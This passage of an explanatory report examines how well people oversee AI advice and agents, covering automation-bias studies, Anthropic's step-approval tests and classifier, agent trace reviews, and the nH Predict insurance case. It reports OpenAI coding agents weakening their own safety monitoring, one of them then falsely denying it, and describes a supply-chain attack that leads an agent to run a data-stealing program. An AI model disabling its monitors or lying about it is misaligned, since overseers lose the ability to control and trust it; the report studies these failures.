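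The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work, and when they viewed AI more favourably. Of all these results, this is the most relevant to the loan pipeline, where an employee can approve step 7 with a click but would have to reopen step 3 to disagree.

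The explanations that designers often add to help people spot bad advice can make over-reliance worse, because a plausible reason for a wrong answer is persuasive. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. By that standard, a list of the deposits behind the label "irregular" would be useful, since an employee can compare it with the bank statements in a minute. A paragraph on why irregular income is risky would be much harder to check. Making people decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, but according to *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), people like and trust such designs less.

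*Stuck on Suggestions* notes that most research links automation bias to doing several tasks at once, but that it also occurs when people have only one task, possibly because the advice is hard to verify. Studies of time pressure have produced conflicting results, and the effect may depend on the task.

Rare errors are harder to catch. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A more accurate system can still be safer overall. Suppose a reviewer stops 45% of errors when 30% of the advice is wrong, but only 20% of errors when 1% of it is wrong. Uncaught errors then fall from 16.5% of cases to 0.8%. But for a loan applicant whose file contains an error, the chance that it gets through rises from 55% to 80%.

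### People who reject good advice

It also matters how often people turn down advice that is right, because a reviewer who rejected everything would have a catch rate of 100% but be no help. Researchers call a tendency to reject correct advice *algorithm aversion*. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the topic find it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. These experts also seem best at resisting wrong advice, so part of their higher catch rate may come from being harder to persuade in general.

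Kahn and colleagues report that both cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice. That figure is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer and there was nothing to change. It covers 1,592 rounds for the public and 516 for the cadets, which is about the number of easier rounds in which each group received any AI advice.

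A trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, gives a clearer example of people failing to benefit from good advice. Fifty physicians, half of whom had access to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access and 74% for those without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why access helped so little. The physicians may have asked GPT-4 poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) mentions a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance, so the failure may depend on how doctors use the model.

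*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of the scores so that results from different tasks can be compared. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23).

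The result depended largely on whether the person or the AI was more accurate alone. In one set of experiments, the AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people managed 55%, and people who had the AI's advice reached 69%, so adding a human decision-maker lowered accuracy. With photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Across all the experiments, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

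This result is awkward for human oversight because more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews as AI improves. It doesn't mean that companies should remove the reviewer. The experiments mostly scored accuracy on tasks where the person and the AI each made a complete decision, and their results varied widely. A loan officer might also do something that these tests don't measure, such as telephone the translator. But the results are a reason not to assume that giving a person the final say makes a decision more accurate.

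### Testing a whole screening programme

Breast screening provides the best evidence that people and AI can work well together in practice. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI highlighted suspicious areas and sorted the mammograms by risk. One radiologist read the low-risk mammograms, and two read the high-risk ones.

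Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists also had about 44% less reading with AI. Cancers that appeared between screenings were slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, but the difference could be due to chance. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm, or deaths from breast cancer, so some of the extra detections may not have benefited anyone.

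It may seem odd that radiologists do better with AI in Sweden when AI misled them so badly in the experiments. The explanation is largely arithmetic. Suppose the AI flags a share a of cancers, and radiologists find a share f of the flagged ones and a share m of the ones it misses. Together they find

a·f + (1 − a)·m

Suppose a group of radiologists, working without AI, would find 74% of the cancers an AI flags and 74% of those it misses. With the AI, they find 85% of the cancers it flags but only 39% of those it misses, the rate Taib and colleagues measured. If the AI flags 90% of cancers, the radiologists find 80% overall, an improvement. In the test set Taib and colleagues assembled, the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers. With that mix, the same radiologists, behaving the same way, would find only 69% and appear to be worse off with the AI.

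The Swedish trial is compatible with strong automation bias because it tested a whole workflow, which shows whether the gains from AI outweigh the losses at the error rate that occurs in practice, while experiments with planted errors show only what happens when the AI is wrong. A small 2025 eye-tracking study, also led by Gommers, shows how one habit could produce both results. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that radiologists with AI looked longer at the areas it flagged and less at the rest of the breast. Their overall accuracy improved, according to the radiological society RSNA (2025), but this way of looking would also make it easier to miss a cancer that the AI had not flagged.

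A workflow trial also tests more than a person's response to advice. The Swedish programme changed how many radiologists read each image. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) notes that the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial is not evidence for letting a bank's software reject 2,000 applicants before anyone opens their files.

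Other evidence from ordinary practice is mixed. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, physicians with a chatbot's help wrote notes almost indistinguishable from those of physicians without it. The physicians with the chatbot evidently weren't copying its assessments wholesale, although this comparison could easily miss an occasional bad suggestion that someone followed.

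### Skills that fade

Bainbridge warned that operators who rarely do a task themselves lose the skill they need to take over. A study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, now provides some direct evidence of this among clinicians. Nineteen experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres began using AI that detects adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies the doctors performed without the AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months afterwards.

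The comparison was not randomised, so changes in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop. Nobody has shown that the loss lasts or that it happens in other specialties. The benefit can be large while the AI is switched on, and in a separate randomised trial of 685 patients, similar software raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. But a reviewer has to notice what the AI has missed, which takes the same skill as working without it. If that skill fades, a catch rate measured when a bank introduces its software will overstate the rate a year later, and an experiment that lasts an afternoon cannot detect the change.

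### From one judgement to a chain

A radiologist who doubts a suggested rating can look at the mammogram, but the employee at step 7 of the loan pipeline sees only a score and a rule. Wrong advice in these experiments usually came with evidence against it, which let the researchers classify it as wrong. They gave each participant a series of separate cases, so a mistake on one image did not affect the next. They also scored each answer separately, so the results could not have shown a cumulative violation.

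Participants in these experiments were also choosing an answer, whereas someone who approves an agent's steps mostly lets the work continue or stops it, and may do so hundreds of times a day. Researchers have begun to test people on such permission requests directly.

Multiplying results from single judgements also doesn't give the catch rate of a chain. Suppose the bank's software misreads a deposit at step 2, and eight employees each review one step. Each would catch this kind of mistake 45% of the time if they had the bank statements. If all eight had the statements and checked independently, the error would get past them less than 1% of the time. But only the employee at step 2 compares the figures with the statements. The others receive a number that looks like any other, so the error could get through 55% of the time, and the bank's records would show eight approvals in either case.

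## Experiments and usage records on approving an agent's steps

Anthropic ran a large direct test of step approval shortly before it stopped making it the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and approved or refused the agent's requests as they came up. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

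### One dangerous command per session

The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6%). Anthropic's automated check, a *classifier* that sorts an agent's actions into those to allow and those to block, stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers refused 6 that it allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

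| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. Some dangerous commands probably look harmless to both people and software, much as different language models tend to share the same wrong answers. A person who saw only a few doubtful requests might do better than these testers, who also had to get through all the routine ones.

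The testers' catch rate also fell during a session, from about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early on to about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue would explain the testers' decline, but it may also be that those who got through more than 50 requests had clicked quickly from the start. At eight requests per application, an employee at the bank would reach the fiftieth request during the seventh application of the day. Later applicants would then get less protection than the first few, for reasons unrelated to their files.

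The 13.6% could be too low or too high for real work. The testers were not working on their own code, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them, and people who could lose a real database may read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous. In ordinary work, a harmful command may look much like the ones around it. Harmful commands are probably also rarer at work than one per session, and the automation-bias experiments suggest that people catch fewer errors when errors are rare.

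There are other reasons to doubt the 89%. Anthropic built the classifier, commissioned the study and sells a product that gets more done when it doesn't have to stop for approval. It doesn't list the planted commands, and "clearly dangerous" ones may resemble the cases the classifier's rules describe. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of an earlier version, reports that the classifier missed 17% of a sample of 52 actions from real sessions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, because it came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

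In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, it might take a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic warned that the classifier was "not a drop-in replacement" for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

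The classifier seems to achieve its high catch rate without refusing nearly everything. In the earlier test, it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents. The tester study doesn't report how often either the testers or the classifier stopped harmless commands.

Simon Willison, a developer who commented on the study the day after Anthropic published it, finds it convincing that people stop reading requests, but points out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also describes an attack that might get past any version of the classifier. The agent follows a piece of software's instructions to download some files with a particular program before running the tests, and that program secretly sends the user's data to an attacker. An attentive person could also approve the request to run the program, because it looks like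 ordinary preparation and the command on the screen doesn't show the harm.

### Showing people more of the process

If a single command gives a reviewer too little information, one remedy is to show them everything the agent has done. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, using three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser and displays a *trace*, a running list of its steps with summaries and screenshots.

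In the first study, participants had the agent do three tasks at once. They could edit its plan, take over the browser and approve consequential actions. The results were still wrong for 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 calculations of a family's savings from annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer. Another participant read in the trace that the shopping cart held three items and believed it, although there were only two. A trace is the agent's own account of its work, so a reviewer who reads every line can still be misled.

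The second study compared three ways to summarise the trace of a finished task. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The study used different tasks for each design, which may explain some of the difference. Several participants said they had accepted a wrong answer because the process looked sensible, and one wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". An employee at step 7 of the loan pipeline could accept the translator's refusal for the same reason.

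For the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the trace and linked each item to its evidence. Twelve new participants judged eight finished tasks, four with the standard display and four with the new one. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when participants found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
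| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Accuracy rose by two judgements out of 48. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the two extra correct judgements came from accepting correct answers. If so, the new display didn't help people catch more errors, but it made them more confident about the ones they missed.

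With 12 participants, these estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the one for the rise in confidence only just excludes it. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand, relying on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick. Those ticks may be one reason for the misplaced confidence.

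Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. One said they trusted the agent to have searched thoroughly, because "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong".

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that people generally avoided manipulative website designs more often when supervising an agent than when working alone, although not because they became more observant. The study tested 16 "dark patterns", designs that push people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a box that is already ticked. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and eight while watching a recording of Operator, OpenAI's web agent. They could pause the recording, let it continue, or skip the task to show that they disagreed with the agent. Participants avoided 10 of the designs more often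 when supervising, 4 equally often and 2 less often. For settings ticked in advance, avoidance rose from 33% to 80%.

Yet supervisors said they had noticed a manipulation in only about a third of tasks, compared with about two-fifths when they worked alone. They followed what the agent was doing and paid less attention to the rest of the page. Tang and colleagues attribute the better results to caution, because people often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, whether or not they had seen the manipulation. Participants lost nothing by ending a task, while an employee with a queue of loan applications has a reason not to end one. Participants almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked about an important step, such as placing an order. People may therefore review a few serious requests better than a long series of small ones. However, the study didn't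 vary the number of requests, and each design had only about 11 participants per condition.

### Feeling careful and being careful

People who approve bad work may think they have checked it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, distinguish three meanings of "oversight". *Perceived* oversight is how carefully people think they checked and how confident they are in the result. *Behavioural* oversight is what they visibly did, such as reading the code, running it or asking the agent questions. *Effective* oversight means they found the problem and fixed it.

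To measure all three, the researchers gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills six short tasks and a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a *silent defect*, a fault that the checks did not detect. Participants' code had to pass the checks before they could hand it in, but the researchers had told them the checks covered only basic functions.

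People easily found the visible faults but fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The number of tasks that reached each stage shows that few people had simply accepted the agent's work.

| Stage | Tasks with a silent defect |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the required test | 65 |
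| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted test. The largest drop was from the tasks in which people checked the code at all to those in which they checked something relevant. In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal this. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. To think of that test, a person has to ask what could be wrong with this particular program. In five tasks, people ran a test that exposed the defect but did not see what the result meant.

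An audit that counted clicks, tests or questions to the agent would have found extra oversight in 92% of these tasks, but people fixed the defect in less than half that share. Time spent was a better sign of whether they caught it. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time may have gone into fixing it. When they caught it, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably separate good checking from bad.

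After three tasks, the researchers showed participants their results, including what they had missed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Participants checked about as often as before, but their checks were more relevant, and they understood the results of those checks better. Practice may explain part of the gain. Step approval seldom provides such feedback, and an employee who approves the label "irregular" may never learn that a reliable applicant was refused a loan because of it.

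A visible fault may also make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible fault, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people. If it holds, even one correct result can be enough to make people less careful, and a pipeline that is usually right produces many correct results.

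Catch rates rose with programming skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Rates also ranged from 8% in the hardest task to 75% in the easiest, so the overall rate of 39% depends partly on which defects the researchers chose. A third of the tasks contained a silent defect, far more than most people would expect at work. One participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort.

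The catch rate here and in the trace studies was several times the 13.6% of Anthropic's testers. These participants spent minutes judging each piece of finished work and knew that was their job, while the testers saw one bad request among many. The gap shows that a catch rate depends as much on how people are asked to judge as on who they are. It doesn't measure the benefit of outcome review over step approval, because the people and tasks also differed. Even with more time and a finished result, participants missed around half of the errors.

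### What approval rates show

Usage records come from real tasks rather than the artificial ones in experiments, but they rarely show which actions were harmful. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of single actions in Claude Code (93% in its earlier account) and takes this as a sign that many approve by reflex. That may be true, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to show it.

Suppose a share h of requests is harmful, a user refuses a share c of those, and also refuses a share f of the harmless ones. The user then approves

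1 − hc − (1 − h)f

of all requests. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a user who catches every harmful request and turns down 2.9% of the harmless ones approves 97%. A user who catches none and turns down 3% of the harmless ones also approves 97%. When harm is rare, the approval rate mostly reflects how often people reject harmless requests, and it hardly changes with the catch rate.

The 39% rejection rate for plans is slightly more informative, since it shows that users are willing to refuse. But users would probably reject more plans than commands even if they read both with equal care. A plan is written in ordinary language before any work is done, and a user may reject it only because they prefer another approach. There is much less to disagree about in a request to list the files in a folder. The tester study is still the best evidence that people approve commands without reading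 them, because the researchers knew which command was harmful.

Many users have also arranged to see fewer requests. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Anthropic considers many of these rules equivalent in practice to allowing everything. For example, a rule that permits any Python program also permits one that deletes files. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission requests. So the 97% covers only the requests that users still received. A company could truthfully say that its software asks for approval by default even if its employees had turned off most of the requests.

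Anthropic also compared real sessions that used manual approval with sessions that used an automated check. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A language model then rated how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

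The percentages describe only flagged sessions, so they don't establish that the automated check is safer in practice. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, with serious unrequested harm in 10 of each. If the safety systems flagged 159 of the manual sessions and 417 of the automated ones, including every harmful one, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two arrangements were equally safe. Something like this could happen if attempts that the classifier blocks also cause a session to be flagged. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind there were or how many it flagged.

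Users had also chosen their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval because they were working on live systems, where a mistake does more damage. The ratings came from a model and could be wrong too. The gap appeared at every level of severity Anthropic examined, so it is less likely to be a fluke at one threshold, but users' choice of mode could still explain it. A better test would assign users to the two modes at random and count harm in all sessions.

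### How experienced users oversee agents

Users change how they oversee an agent as they get used to it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises a usage study that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users.

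These two trends are compatible because users who approve each action can refuse the next one and seldom need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run can object only by stopping it. Anthropic interprets the pattern as a change of strategy, from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong. In Baum and Laux's terms, these users have moved from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

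The records don't show whether the new strategy catches more harm. The most common reason people gave for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), but 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic notes in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that manual approval was the default at the time, so automatic approval may have risen partly because people changed the setting to suit preferences they already had. People who had a bad experience with an agent may also have stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions.

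Human involvement was lower for harder work. On Anthropic's interface for other companies' software, 87% of actions in simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, involved some form of human oversight, compared with 67% in complex ones, such as writing a compiler. In Claude Code, the agent stopped to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of those stops and asked for approval before acting in 11%. Such questions can bring a person in at a useful moment, but only if the agent recognizes that it is uncertain. Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require approval of every action, because doing so would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, although its later tester study supports it.

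Interviews with developers give some idea of what people do instead of approving each step. In July and August 2025, Microsoft researchers interviewed 17 developers, most of whom used agents daily, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers rarely watched an agent work, and most never set out to read its reasoning. They had less need to watch because they usually gave it small tasks that finished quickly and produced a result they could test.

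When reviewing the finished work, many developers relied on substitutes for reading all the code. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. This makes the 39% rejection rate for plans less reassuring, because reviewing a plan carefully can lead people to skip checking the agent's later work. Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, an assumption that let silent defects go unnoticed in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Developers also skimmed summaries for anything odd, and some trusted the agent most on subjects they knew least about. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading lines that "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same task and felt safer when they agreed, though agents built on similar models may well make the same mistake.

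The researchers describe these habits as practical adaptations, not laziness. Developers have to review the code again after each revision because the agent may have changed something elsewhere. Several also adjusted their effort to the stakes. One read and approved every line that went into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Such choices can be sensible when the person who decides how closely to look also bears the consequences of a mistake, but a loan officer who skims doesn't bear the consequences that the translator does.

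Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers. All 17 used agents at least weekly, and most worked in well-resourced technology firms. The interviews recorded what these developers said they do but did not measure how many errors they miss. Agents have also become much more capable since the summer of 2025 and take on longer tasks, where a quick look at the result is a weaker check.

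### When an agent stretches an instruction

An approval or instruction can also affect later steps if the agent takes it to permit more than the person meant. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two such cases among agents it used internally for coding. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to leave safety monitoring in place, but took routine instructions as permission to weaken it. One then falsely told its user that it hadn't removed the monitor. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

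OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation for the behaviour yet, but that it might be a "benign" form of over-persistence, in which an agent pushes too hard to complete its task. A handful of cases from one company can't show how common the problem is or whether step approval would have prevented it, since a person might have refused the change or approved it as routine coding.

Anthropic's classifier made a related mistake when it treated "clean up the PR" as consent to something the user had never mentioned. In each case the instruction was real, but it did not cover the action. A reviewer who asks only whether a person ever said yes would miss this, so a request for approval should name the action and its effect rather than rely on an earlier, vaguer yes.

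The false denial also matters because participants in *Looks Fine to Me* often asked the agent to check its own work, and people who review a trace depend on the agent's description of what it did. If an employee at the bank wants to know whether the old address affected the translator's score, the agent's answer isn't enough. They need a record of the score's inputs that the agent can't edit.

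## Health care: records and lawsuits about predictions that settle care

Software can influence a decision by shaping the work people do before they make it. The best-documented example in health care is nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need post-acute care, the nursing and rehabilitation that follow a hospital stay. Its owner, naviHealth, manages this care for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for people over 65. The government pays these insurers a fixed amount per member, so they save money when a patient leaves a nursing facility sooner.

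UnitedHealth Group, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated the company in 2023 for the health news site STAT, in a series reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. They used internal documents and interviews with patients' families and current and former employees. UnitedHealth denies their central claim that the estimate effectively determines when coverage ends.

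### From an estimate to a denial

nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of 6 million earlier patients, and produces an estimated length of stay and a target discharge date. For Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, it estimated 16.6 days. Her insurer, a client of naviHealth, stopped paying on the 17th day, although she couldn't dress herself or push a walker without help. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director had cited the estimate in arguing that she no longer qualified. A judge later called the decision "at best, speculative". This happened in 2019, so the estimate already influenced some decisions before UnitedHealth bought the company.

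An estimate based on similar patients is a poor guide to how long one particular patient needs, because some of those patients will have stayed much longer than the average. The length of past stays also depends on more than recovery. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that some people leave because they can't pay or have poor insurance. If the database includes a patient who had to leave on day 16 for that reason, it counts 16 days as the care that patient needed.

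naviHealth also used the estimates to set targets for its care coordinators, the nurses and therapists who follow patients through their stay. Internal documents set a target of keeping stays within 3% of the estimated days in 2022, and within 1% in 2023. The target applied to a coordinator's patients as a group. If the estimates for ten patients add up to 100 days, the ten can stay no more than 101 days between them. A coordinator who gets one patient five extra days must then save at least four days among the other nine.

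A naviHealth spokesperson told STAT that the target was one of several performance measures and that the company did not apply it to the care of individual patients. But a coordinator judged even partly on the target has a reason to shorten a patient's stay. Amber Lynch, a former coordinator, said naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including this target, and also for filing documents late.

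According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), coordinators can approve further care or refer the case to a medical director, who is always a physician, but they cannot deny coverage themselves. The company has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors. It says the directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict.

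According to the same filing, coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates of these reviews but make the final decision on the schedule themselves. A medical director could therefore ignore the estimate and still receive the file on a date based on it, from a coordinator whose target depended on it. The employee at step 7 of the loan pipeline is in a similar position, but a medical director has the authority and, in principle, the medical records to reach a different conclusion.

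Some employees doubted that the directors used those records. In 2021, coordinators complained that physicians had ended coverage for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare treats as skilled care. A supervisor told them that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". naviHealth said it was unaware of these complaints and trains its physicians to read every document in a case.

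Referring a case to a physician can make a denial more likely. Until November 2023, coordinators could not approve rehabilitation for most permanent nursing home residents and had to send those requests to a physician. One current and one former employee told STAT that the physicians almost always refused. naviHealth disputed this and said it had referred the cases because they were complex, but it also said it did not know its denial rates. Because such a rule prevents coordinators from approving care, it protects patients only if physicians are at least as willing to approve it.

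Several former employees thought nH Predict was useful for understanding what patients would need, but they objected to managers treating its predictions as deadlines instead of guides after UnitedHealth bought the company. If their account is right, this is decision-support drift, but managers encouraged it, much as some managers in the Polish employment service discouraged advisers from overriding its algorithm.

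### Appeals that start the process again

Patients can appeal when coverage ends, first through a faster review by an outside contractor and later before a judge. An appeal comes closer to outcome review, because someone outside the company looks at the patient's case and can reverse the result, but it may come too late to help. nH Predict predicted that Dolores Millam, who had broken her leg, would need about 15 days in a nursing home. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, stopped paying a few days after that period ended, when staff still had to move her with a hoist. She lost her first two appeals and stayed for nearly three months, at a cost of almost $40,000, before a judge ruled that the insurer should pay.

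A successful appeal may also protect a patient for only a few days. A former coordinator told STAT that a supervisor had instructed her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won, so that the company could start another review. She said another denial almost always followed. Gary Bent, who was recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals within weeks and lost the third. He went home with a fever, and the next day an ambulance took him to hospital, where he spent three weeks recovering from bacterial meningitis.

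naviHealth's explanation is that circumstances change, for example when a family installs a ramp, and that it sometimes disagrees with the contractor's finding. Both are legitimate reasons to look at a case again. Even so, the contractor can reverse one denial but can't change the target or the review schedule that may have led to it, so the patient has to keep winning while the company needs to win only once.

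### What the Senate report adds

The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare and two other insurers. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the subcommittee's majority staff, gives the share of requests for *prior authorisation* (the insurer's approval before care begins) that UnitedHealthcare initially denied.

| Type of request | Denied in 2019 | Denied in 2022 |
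|---|---|---|
| All care | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| Post-acute care | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities only | 1.4% | 12.6% |

The overall denial rate hardly changed, so anyone who saw only that figure would have missed the change in post-acute care. The subcommittee's staff therefore recommended that Medicare collect denial rates for each type of care.

These figures don't show that nH Predict caused the increase. They count requests that UnitedHealthcare denied before care began, and the company told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not make decisions about admission. Walter and Millam, by contrast, lost coverage during a stay, and Walter had a different insurer. UnitedHealthcare was also introducing other software at the time. In an early test of one program, reviewers worked faster and denied more requests, which the company attributed to evidence that earlier reviewers had missed.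 That could be correct, so some of the extra denials may have been justified.

Later evidence supports part of STAT's reporting on admissions. In December 2023, employees told STAT that naviHealth had used the algorithm to screen prior-authorisation requests until that summer. UnitedHealth told the court in 2026 that coordinators had not used it for any part of reviewing those requests since May 2023, which implies they had used it before then. The company still maintains that its physicians never relied on it to deny a request.

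### What the lawsuit can establish

In November 2023, patients and the families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota. The case, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, is named after a Wisconsin man who had broken his leg and ankle. In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. The claims based on the insurance contract survived because UnitedHealth's policy documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide insurance claims. The court will have to determine whether the company followed those documents.

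This question is narrower than whether patients lost care they needed. The plaintiffs could win by showing that software replaced the promised human decision, even if some of the denials were medically correct. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) also argues that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the human review it included, a theory of harm that does not depend on anyone's medical condition.

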